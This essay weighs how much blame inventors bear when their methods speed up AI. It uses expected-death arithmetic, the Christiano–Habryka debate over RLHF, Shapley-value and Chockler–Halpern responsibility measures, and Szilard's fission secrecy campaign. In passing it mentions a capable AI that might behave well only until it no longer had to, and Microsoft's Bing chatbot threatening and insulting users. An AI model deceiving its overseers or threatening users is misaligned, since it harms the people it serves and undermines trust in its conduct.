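Suppose that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance by one percentage point. This is purely an illustration. Two weeks is 14/365 of a year, so an inventor who brings advanced AI forward by two weeks raises the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that gives:

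14/365 × 0.01 × 8 billion ≈ 3.1 million expected deaths

"Expected" here means an average over everything that might happen. The two weeks will almost certainly make no difference, but there is about a 1 in 2,600 chance that they determine whether everyone dies. The expected figure leaves out people who would otherwise have been born later, and counting them would make it much larger.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reaches the same figure of one percentage point a year by guesswork. McAleese estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody had built superintelligent AI in 2022, and about 50 years for researchers to make it safe. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain and hopes only that they are right to within a factor of ten. If they are, the two weeks could account for anywhere from 300,000 to 30 million expected deaths.

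Delay has risks too, because safe superintelligent AI might protect people from other dangers. McAleese, relying mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, finds that asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. Dangers from future technologies, such as engineered pandemics, worry McAleese more, since together they might add about 8 percentage points over the century. McAleese thinks that if this risk were larger or growing, it could be a reason to speed AI up. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. It would outweigh a full percentage point of risk reduction from preparation only if most of it fell within a few years.

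### Two weeks more of the benefits

Advanced AI might also save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligent AI could prevent all of these deaths, getting it two weeks sooner would save about 2.4 million people.

This is so close to 3.1 million that modest changes in the assumptions reverse the result.

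| Fall in extinction risk per year of preparation | Share of ordinary deaths that AI prevents | Expected deaths from less preparation | Deaths prevented by the earlier date | Net effect of two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | All | 3.1 million | 2.4 million | 0.7 million more deaths |
| 1 point | Half | 3.1 million | 1.2 million | 1.9 million more deaths |
| 0.25 points | All | 0.8 million | 2.4 million | 1.6 million fewer deaths |
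| 0.25 points | Half | 0.8 million | 1.2 million | 0.4 million fewer deaths |

About 0.78% of the world's population dies each year. If AI prevents every ordinary death, getting it a year earlier is therefore as good as spending that year on preparation that lowers the risk of AI going wrong by about 0.78 percentage points. This slightly overstates the case for the earlier date, since nobody gets the benefits if AI goes wrong. Nobody knows whether a year of preparation would lower the risk by more or less than that, or how to measure it.

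Bostrom's own models are much more favourable to building superintelligent AI. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligent AI led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building the AI immediately would give people longer lives on average than never building it, even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years.

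Bostrom gets these results by counting only the interests of people who already exist. In an introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he has left out other important factors. The biggest is probably future generations. In earlier work, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays made extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

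### Whether an earlier method means earlier AI

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that bringing a method forward by two weeks brings advanced AI forward by two weeks. In 1986 this was probably false. Researchers didn't have enough data and computing power to make full use of backpropagation until about twenty years later, so a short delay to the *Nature* paper might not have delayed ChatGPT at all. By 2012 they had both, and a week of Hinton's time may well have had a larger effect on when advanced AI arrives than a week in 1986 did.

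The calculation also assumes that people prepare at a steady rate. If they start only after seeing what AI can do, an earlier discovery makes them prepare earlier too, and they may lose no time. They do lose time if progress speeds up instead of just starting earlier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. It also argues that much of this research is useful only if somebody can stop when the results look bad. For example, two more weeks of testing help little if a company will release its model regardless of the results.

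Hinton therefore can't conclude that he made little difference just because the delay would have been short. To conclude that he did harm, his critics would need to know several things that nobody knows.

### A safety method that helped sell chatbots

Paul Christiano is one of the few researchers who have tried to work out how much they sped up AI. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI to do what people want.

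1. A language model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Programmers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer.
3. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is needed because people can't read and compare millions of answers themselves.

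Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and was the first author of that year's paper on RLHF, as *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* notes. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he never expected RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge whether an answer is good and a capable system might behave well only until it no longer had to. But most researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to get a simple version working so that people would start on the improvements.

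Christiano considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. An early attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to expand. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first language project in 2019, and Christiano later took over the team. Its next paper brought the method close to ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before it released ChatGPT.

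### Christiano's verdict on his own work

Christiano thinks the research did more good than harm. More ambitious safety proposals use the same ingredients, and researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. He says that if safety researchers avoided everything that made AI more useful, they might do no engineering at all and would be badly prepared when it mattered.

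He takes seriously the objection that useful AI attracts money and so speeds up dangerous AI, but he thinks the effect was small. Other techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and somebody would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He also thinks that holding it back would have saved less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he thinks an extra week in 2018 was worth less than an extra week later.

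In a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano guesses "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who did the most to speed up AI from 2017 to 2020, but not among the top ten. He thinks he accelerated progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

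Assuming, for illustration, that a year is worth one percentage point of extinction risk, four days are worth about 0.01 points, or nearly 900,000 expected deaths. His research would have offset this harm if it also lowered the chance of extinction by the same amount, about 1 in 9,000. It could plausibly have done that by getting safety researchers started on practical work, but it may not have, and no experiment could detect an effect that small.

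### The critics

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Christiano had badly underestimated the effect. In the comments on Christiano's LessWrong essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka argued that RLHF was most of the reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

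Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, if not before. He estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He worried even more that new companies would join the race and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the smaller laboratories.

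They were therefore much closer than they first sounded. Under the same assumption, RLHF research would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.15 to 0.31 percentage points to make up for Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks. That would be a demanding target for one technique, though Habryka blamed RLHF for about half or more of ChatGPT's effect, not necessarily all of it.

They also disagreed about who would have replaced Christiano. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done this work or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held off if Christiano had argued that RLHF would speed up AI. So by deciding against the work, Christiano could perhaps have stopped Schulman too. The usual excuse, that someone else would have done it anyway, depends on the replacement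 deciding independently.

Christiano conceded that the more advanced methods he had hoped RLHF would lead to mostly didn't work on models the size of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the size they needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other safety problems in the meantime. This weakens his case more than anything Habryka said about investment, because starting the harder work early was meant to be the main benefit.

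### What has happened since

In February 2023, a few weeks after the essay, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Habryka had seen an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that a company couldn't sell a chatbot without the method. Others replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Neither side knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

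GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have alerted people to AI's progress anyway, ChatGPT brought that forward by 15 weeks at most. But OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 as well, so its success doesn't show what would have happened without RLHF.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks Christiano only partly faced up to what he had done. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) recalls Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into saying terrible things. He argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages. At the time he was torn, because people also learn to make AI safe by working on real systems.

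Two years later, Nielsen (2025) was less torn. In *ASI existential risk*, he says he believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. Speed is part of his reason, but he thinks the main danger is the power that advanced AI will give people, whether or not they can control it. He also thinks armies or criminals can use the same training techniques for their own purposes. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have released models with few or no safeguards against helping to make biological weapons.

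Events have supported the critics' view of the direction of the effect. Competition and investment have grown enormously, and Amodei, the manager who persuaded Christiano to use real people, now runs one of the leading competitors. But the size of the race is poor evidence of how much RLHF contributed to it. A race this large, with this much money to be made, might well have started within a few months for some other reason, as Christiano expected.

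### Speeding up protection instead

Many risks depend on how long a danger exists before there is protection against it. Suppose fraudsters will be able to clone any voice perfectly in three years, and banks will be able to detect cloned voices in five. People will be exposed for two years. Bringing detection forward by a year cuts the exposure to one year, bringing cloning forward by a year extends it to three, and bringing both forward by a year leaves it at two.

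In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed differential technological development: he advised people to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and to accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks (quoted in McAleese). *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments, funders and companies apply this idea by favouring three kinds of protective technology. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in a separate chapter. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies protect people without changing it. Substitutes, such as solar power, serve the same purpose as a riskier technology.

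The proposal to bring protective discoveries forward suits people who believe that discoveries are inevitable, because it doesn't require anyone to prevent one. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, grants that people may eventually invent everything worth inventing, but argues that the order is often a matter of luck. There was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages, for example, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. A protective project is also easier to organise than a ban, because it needs only one willing funder, while a ban fails if one laboratory ignores it.

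Bringing protective technologies forward requires people to know which ones are protective and to be able to change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so early support made later panels cheaper. It is harder to foresee how a discovery will be used. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. He was told that this work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth bombers. If military censors during the Cold War couldn't recognise a military technology, a university researcher can't be expected to do much better.

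### Can anyone sort a general-purpose method?

Sandberg thinks the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. Backpropagation, for example, trains both the network that clones a voice and the network that detects the clone, so developing it sooner brings both forward. Whether the gap between them grows or shrinks depends on who uses the method first and how hard each task is, and researchers couldn't foresee either in 1986.

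RLHF was much more specialised, and its inventors intended it for safety, but it still can't be classed as purely safety or purely capabilities research. The training that stops a chatbot from insulting people also makes it a product people will pay for. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) finds the same problem in research on truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by gaining factual knowledge, which makes it more capable in general, or by getting better at signalling uncertainty. The paper advises safety researchers to concentrate on the second kind of improvement, and to report how their work affects general ability as well as safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) likewise recommends measuring safety with metrics that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

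These tests are sensible for a finished technique that somebody can try on a model. They would probably have counted against RLHF, though Christiano would answer that safety researchers learned things from building it that the tests would not have measured. The tests are little help to someone who has just invented a general method, because most of its effects will depend on products that don't exist yet.

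Nielsen suggests asking instead whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or helps the rest of society govern AI and defend itself. This question is about control, and a researcher can sometimes answer it before anyone knows what a method will do. Christiano could have answered it in 2017, because he worked for an AI company. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams would easily have passed this test in 1986, because they published in a journal and no company stood to gain much. But companies later gained more from backpropagation than almost anyone.

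Specific uses are easier to separate into helpful and harmful than the methods behind them. Someone who invents a better way to train neural networks on speech can't make it useful only to banks, but can build a detector for cloned voices before publishing the method. If a rival is about to publish the same method anyway, the detector may be the only part of the work that changes how many people lose their savings to voice-cloning scams.

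## How can credit and blame be divided between inventors and deployers?

Counterfactual impact shows what one person changed, but it works badly for dividing an outcome among several people. If everyone involved could have been replaced, each person's impact can be zero, even though together they caused something large. Game theorists and computer scientists have proposed measures that avoid this result, but they differ in how much of an outcome they attribute to an inventor.

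### Two researchers and two companies

Suppose a kind of voice-cloning fraud becomes possible once at least one researcher publishes a training method and at least one company builds a product with it. Two researchers, A and B, independently publish the method, and two companies, S and T, build products with it.

Without A, the companies would have used B's paper, so A had no counterfactual impact. By the same reasoning, neither did B, S or T. But if none of the four had acted, the fraud would not have happened.

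The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids this problem. Calculating it means imagining the four joining a project one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the person whose arrival makes the fraud possible gets all the responsibility for it. A person's Shapley value is their average share over all the orders.

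Four people can join in 24 orders, and A makes the fraud possible in six of them:

- A joins second, right after S or T (four orders).
- A joins third, after both S and T (two orders).

In the other 18 orders, either A arrives before any company or B has already teamed up with one. A's share is therefore 6/24, or a quarter. The others are in the same position, so they get a quarter each.

Now suppose T doesn't exist. The remaining three can join in six orders.

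| Order of joining | Who makes the fraud possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, S | S |
| B, A, S | S |
| A, S, B | S |
| B, S, A | S |
| S, A, B | A |
| S, B, A | B |

S gets 4/6, or two thirds, and A and B get a sixth each. S gets more because no other company could take its place. If there were one researcher and two companies instead, the researcher would get two thirds. With ten researchers and one company, the company would get 10/11 and each researcher 1/110. AI research today is closer to the last case, since thousands of people publish methods and only a few companies can afford to train the largest models.

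Historically, the researchers came first. If only that order counted, S would get everything for arriving last. Averaging over all the orders removes that arbitrary advantage.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. It is the only rule that meets their three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, a person's share does not depend on their name, and people who add more to the blame of every possible group get at least as large a share.

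One method of dividing blame starts with how much the group deserves, which depends on how easily its members could have coordinated. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit, the group is very much to blame. If no two of them speak the same language, it is hardly to blame at all. Most of the people who found backpropagation didn't know about each other, so they were more like the fishermen with no common language. A handful of large AI companies that know each other well are more like the fishermen who could easily have agreed.

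Blame also depends on how much a person would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that fails to pass a good bill. One member who voted against it gets a blame score of 0.12 if changing her vote would have meant a loss of 500 units, but 0.07 if the loss would have been 2,000. By this standard, an inventor who could have added a safeguard in an afternoon deserves more blame than one who would have had to give up a career to do it.

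### A rival who never acted

Both researchers in the example published. An inventor who uses the replacement excuse usually has in mind someone who didn't publish but would have if the inventor hadn't. Before calculating a Shapley value, one has to decide whether that person counts as a player. With one company, S, there are three ways to treat such an idle rival, B.

| How to treat B | A's share | B's share | S's share |
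|---|---|---|---|
| Leave B out | 1/2 | None | 1/2 |
| Count B as a player | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Take it as given that B would have published | 0 | None | 1 |

In the last row, S can succeed without A, so A adds nothing in any order. This restates the replacement excuse. If B would have published with probability *p*, A adds 1 − *p* when joining after S and nothing when joining before S, so A's share is (1 − *p*)/2. With a 90% chance of a replacement, A's share is 5% and S's is 95%.

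Counting B as a player gives B a sixth of the blame for a fraud that B did nothing to bring about. That seems as unfair as blaming the nine chemists who never got the weapons job. Taking B's paper as given may help A decide whether to publish, but it makes A's share of the blame depend on a stranger's work in another laboratory.

It therefore seems best to leave B out when dividing blame, and people who actually published should count as players. Under this rule, Parker and LeCun are players in the history of backpropagation, but a student who might have thought of the method in 1990 is not.

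### How close a person was to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask how far a person's act was from deciding the outcome. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If this number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is:

1/(*k* + 1)

Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a degree of 1.

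When both researchers and both companies act, A would be decisive if B hadn't published. That takes one change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If S is the only company, it is already decisive, so its degree is 1.

| Who acted | Measure | A | B | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, S and T | Counterfactual impact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
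| A, B and S | Counterfactual impact | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| | Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | None |
| | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | None |

Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case like the idle rival, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero. Suzy's is 1 if one may imagine that she doesn't throw and Billy misses. If that is too far-fetched because Billy never misses, one has to imagine that he doesn't throw either, and her degree falls to 1/2.

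Similarly, a rival who never published gets a degree of responsibility of zero, and the inventor gets either 1 or 1/2. Nine reliable rivals could reduce the inventor's degree to 1/10, but no number could reduce it to zero. This result seems closer to the truth than counterfactual impact, because the inventor did publish the method that people used.

The measure has weaknesses. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies a version of it to a case in which either of two pairs of people is responsible for an outcome, and one person belongs to both pairs. All three people get 1/2, even though one of them has a special position as a member of both pairs. The Shapley value reflects that difference.

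Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call "degree of responsibility". They imagine a porch that collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Their basic definition treats both people alike, so they suggest giving bigger contributions more weight. That works when contributions can be measured in pounds, but nobody knows how to weigh the 1986 *Nature* paper against the computers that trained GPT-3.

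### How people judge someone who was replaceable

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested whether people hold others less responsible when somebody else could have stepped in. They define replaceability as the chance that at least one replacement would have been available. With *n* possible replacements, each available with probability *p*:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

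If each potential replacement has an independent 50% chance of being available, one makes a person 50% replaceable, two make it 75%, and three make it 87.5%, so the first matters most.

In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants read about a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. They saw which three people had built a ship and how many others in the village had the same trades, then rated each builder's responsibility from 0 to 100. The three builders had contributed equally, but participants held a builder less responsible the more replacements there were. The other half rated gears in a machine, and their ratings followed much the same pattern.

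The second experiment, with another 100 people, also varied how busy the replacements were. A builder whose four replacements had plenty of time got an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 when all four were busy. So participants considered the replacements' availability as well as their number.

In the third, 100 Stanford students also saw how busy the builders had been. The replacements affected ratings as before. Builders who had been less busy got slightly higher ratings, but this result was uncertain. Some participants thought busy people would put in less effort, while others thought they must be more skilled.

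Replaceability had a modest effect on the ratings. Wu and Gerstenberg's statistical model of the first experiment predicts a rating of about 88 for a builder whom nobody could replace and about 60 for one whom somebody would certainly have replaced. In the second experiment, the figures were 77 and 64. A sizeable minority of participants ignored replacements. A model in which only the actual contribution counts best explained the ratings of 31 of the 100 participants in the first experiment, 33 in the second and 21 in the third. One participant explained that a ship needs all three trades, so the builders share the success equally however many others were available.

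In all three experiments, the ship got built and the machine worked, so the results are about credit. Wu and Gerstenberg expect people to also blame someone less for a bad outcome if somebody else would have done the same. They cite Falk and Szech's experiment with mice, but it recorded what people did for money, not how much others blamed them. They also note that people's blame tends to be more extreme than their praise. So it is only a guess that having rivals would reduce an inventor's blame about as much as it reduces their credit. If the guess is right, most people would blame an inventor only slightly less because someone else would have invented the same thing.

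### Do the shares have to add up to one?

The Shapley value divides responsibility like a pie, so a bigger slice for one person leaves less for the others. But the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that nobody becomes less responsible simply because somebody else is responsible too. Another philosopher, Alex Kaiserman, calls the mistake of treating responsibility this way the pie fallacy.

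In a case like Parfit's two shooters, Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that each shooter is as responsible for the death as if he had acted alone. They disagree if the victim is unusually tough and it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thinks this changes nothing, while Kaiserman thinks each shooter is somewhat less responsible, because his shot only contributed to causing the death.

A fraudster needs both the inventor's method and the deployer's product, so the inventor and deployer are like the two shooters whose victim would have survived a single bullet. A rival inventor who also published the method is like an extra shooter whose bullet wasn't needed. The four approaches therefore disagree about what reduces an inventor's responsibility.

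| Approach | Does it fall because the harm also needed a deployer? | Does it fall because a rival also published? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes |
| Chockler and Halpern | No | Yes |
| Kaiserman | Yes | No |
| Zimmerman | No | No |

Kaiserman's reason for reducing the inventor's responsibility is that the inventor's act wasn't enough to cause the harm, not that the deployer takes over some of the blame. He imagines someone who lights the fuse of a bomb outside an enemy's house. The fuse goes out, but a passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The first person is less responsible for the death than if the bomb had gone off as planned, because lighting the fuse wasn't enough to cause the explosion. The same would be true if lightning had relit the fuse, even though nobody could then be blamed for relighting it.

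Zimmerman and Kaiserman are probably right that blame isn't a fixed quantity. If it were, an inventor could become less guilty by persuading more companies to misuse the method. Blomberg similarly argues that a person can be fully to blame for something without being the only one to blame. People who defend an inventor by pointing out how badly a company behaved still have to show that the inventor isn't also to blame.

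Responsibility for an outcome may not always be divisible into shares. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some group wrongs to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient is responsible for a definite percentage of it. ChatGPT is somewhat similar. It needed both backpropagation and a huge amount of text, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

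Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to what the victim lost. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage each person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results fitted some court decisions well. But courts don't always divide compensation. If Suzy and Billy together break a $100 bottle, American law may hold each of them liable for the full $100, although the owner can collect only $100 in total. If Billy has no money, the owner may then recover the whole amount from Suzy.

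Hopfield and Hinton each received half of the money for the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but this doesn't mean that each did half of the work. Credit for a discovery can reasonably add up to more than 100%, since two people may both have been essential. Less reasonably, the total also exceeds 100% because people tend to overestimate their own part in joint work, as Wu and Gerstenberg note.

### From a share of the cause to a share of the blame

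A large causal share doesn't imply much blame. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has a live bullet, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

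Suppose a researcher's method would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for a fraud if the fraud happened. If the researcher reasonably put the chance of the fraud at one in a thousand, their degree of blame would be 0.0005. If they reasonably put it at 40%, their degree of blame would be 0.2. Chockler and Halpern allow for negligence by letting the calculation use what the person should have believed instead of what they did believe.

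Even this definition of blame is narrower than the ordinary one, because it leaves out the person's intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was, by their definitions, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly would also require considering his alternatives. Researchers may likewise have had a good reason to publish, whatever their degree of blame.

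Treating causal shares as blame can also penalise the wrong people. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that the Shapley value can assign the most blame to whoever contributed most to a task. A researcher who did most of the work on a project that later caused harm would get more blame than a colleague who avoided work, even if both were equally careless about the danger.

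Luck also matters. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences that matter morally, and in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* she describes a kind of moral luck that depends on how large a part a person's act plays in causing an outcome. An inventor's share can shrink because a rival published the same week, or grow because a company spent a billion dollars on the method thirty years later. Neither event is evidence of how carefully the inventor behaved.

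### Does accepting a prize mean accepting blame?

Douglas holds scientists responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their research, "good and bad", in an opinion piece in Philosophy of Science Portal's *shadows of science and responsibility* (2011). Her article for Upworthy Science gives the example of a scientist who tries to reduce hunger by breeding crops that survive drought. If the scientist succeeds, people will praise them. It would be odd for the scientist to accept this praise but deny all responsibility for a foreseeable harm on the ground that farmers chose to plant the crops.

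But responsibility for good and bad consequences isn't perfectly symmetrical, even on Douglas's account. A scientist who overlooks an obvious danger is negligent and deserves blame, while one who overlooks an obvious benefit doesn't deserve praise for it when it arrives.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar asymmetry in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. In one version, the chairman knows the programme will harm the environment and says he doesn't care. In the other, he knows it will help the environment and again says he doesn't care. In the harmful version, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but in the helpful version only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Across this experiment and a similar one about soldiers, ratings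 averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harmful versions and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones.

One explanation is that praise and blame both depend on what a person cares about, as philosophers influenced by P. F. Strawson have argued. Someone who knowingly does harm and doesn't care can be blamed for showing too little concern for others, while someone who knowingly does good with the same indifference has shown no concern to praise.

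If researchers who work mainly out of curiosity foresee both medical and military uses and are indifferent to both, people will therefore tend to blame them for the weapons without praising them for the medicine. But few inventors are as indifferent as Knobe's chairman, or as sure of what will happen. Hinton has said that he expected AI to be mainly good, especially for health care, so he could claim some praise for intending those benefits. But he sounded more like the indifferent chairman when he told Bostrom that he carried on because discovery was too sweet.

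Prizes complicate the comparison between credit and blame, because they often reward skill and effort. Mathematicians, for example, win prizes for theorems that nobody expects to use. If a prize rewards skill and effort, its opposite is a reputation for bad science. A researcher can then accept a Nobel Prize for brilliant work without claiming credit for its effects, and has no matching duty to accept blame for them.

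That defence is fairly good for mathematicians but weaker for Nobel laureates. Alfred Nobel's will reserved the prizes for people who had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind", and the 2024 physics prize was for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning", which is what critics would blame an inventor for. A laureate who says that the prize honours only clever physics ignores part of the reason it was given.

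Fritz Haber won the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Carl Bosch scaled the process up for industry and later won a Nobel Prize too. Their ammonia made cheap fertiliser possible, but it also kept Germany supplied with explosives during the First World War. Chemists already knew that nitrogen compounds were useful for both, so anyone who praises Haber for foreseeing better harvests must also accept that he could have foreseen more explosives. This doesn't settle whether he was to blame for the explosives, because he might have thought the food justified the risk.

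An inventor who pleads ignorance of the harms of backpropagation can still accept a prize for the 1986 work, but can't consistently take moral credit for foreseeing the cures. Likewise, an inventor who claims a sixth of the causal responsibility for better cancer scans can't consistently claim only a hundredth for police cameras that rely on the same method to the same extent.

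## Can researchers hold a method back?

An inventor who doesn't want to answer for the uses of a method could decide not to publish it. This achieves little if somebody else is about to publish the same method, so the replacement excuse is also an argument against holding it back. Several scientists have tried to hold methods back anyway, with more varied results than the excuse suggests.

### Szilard's campaign

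The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. Szilard predicted that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

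After the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that they had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was one of only two then trying to find out whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard told him that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other things and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March 1939 the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

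The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Germany had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi now agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

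Joliot refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and he couldn't believe everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced his result, which made secrecy look pointless. The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter, which makes it sound like bad luck, but Joliot had enough other reasons that he might well have refused anyway.

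On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Three German scientists wrote to their government about it in two separate letters, and a British physicist warned his own government. Weart thinks that Szilard's campaign to keep such results secret came "within an inch of success". That judgment seems generous, since Badash and colleagues found that the possibility of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939. The campaign could at most have hidden how strong the evidence for that possibility was.

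### What secrecy changed

Szilard did better in 1940, when he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they couldn't publish.

The most valuable secret was a measurement by Fermi and Anderson. The reactors that physicists had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the two found that carbon would do. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a respected senior colleague, made the same request.

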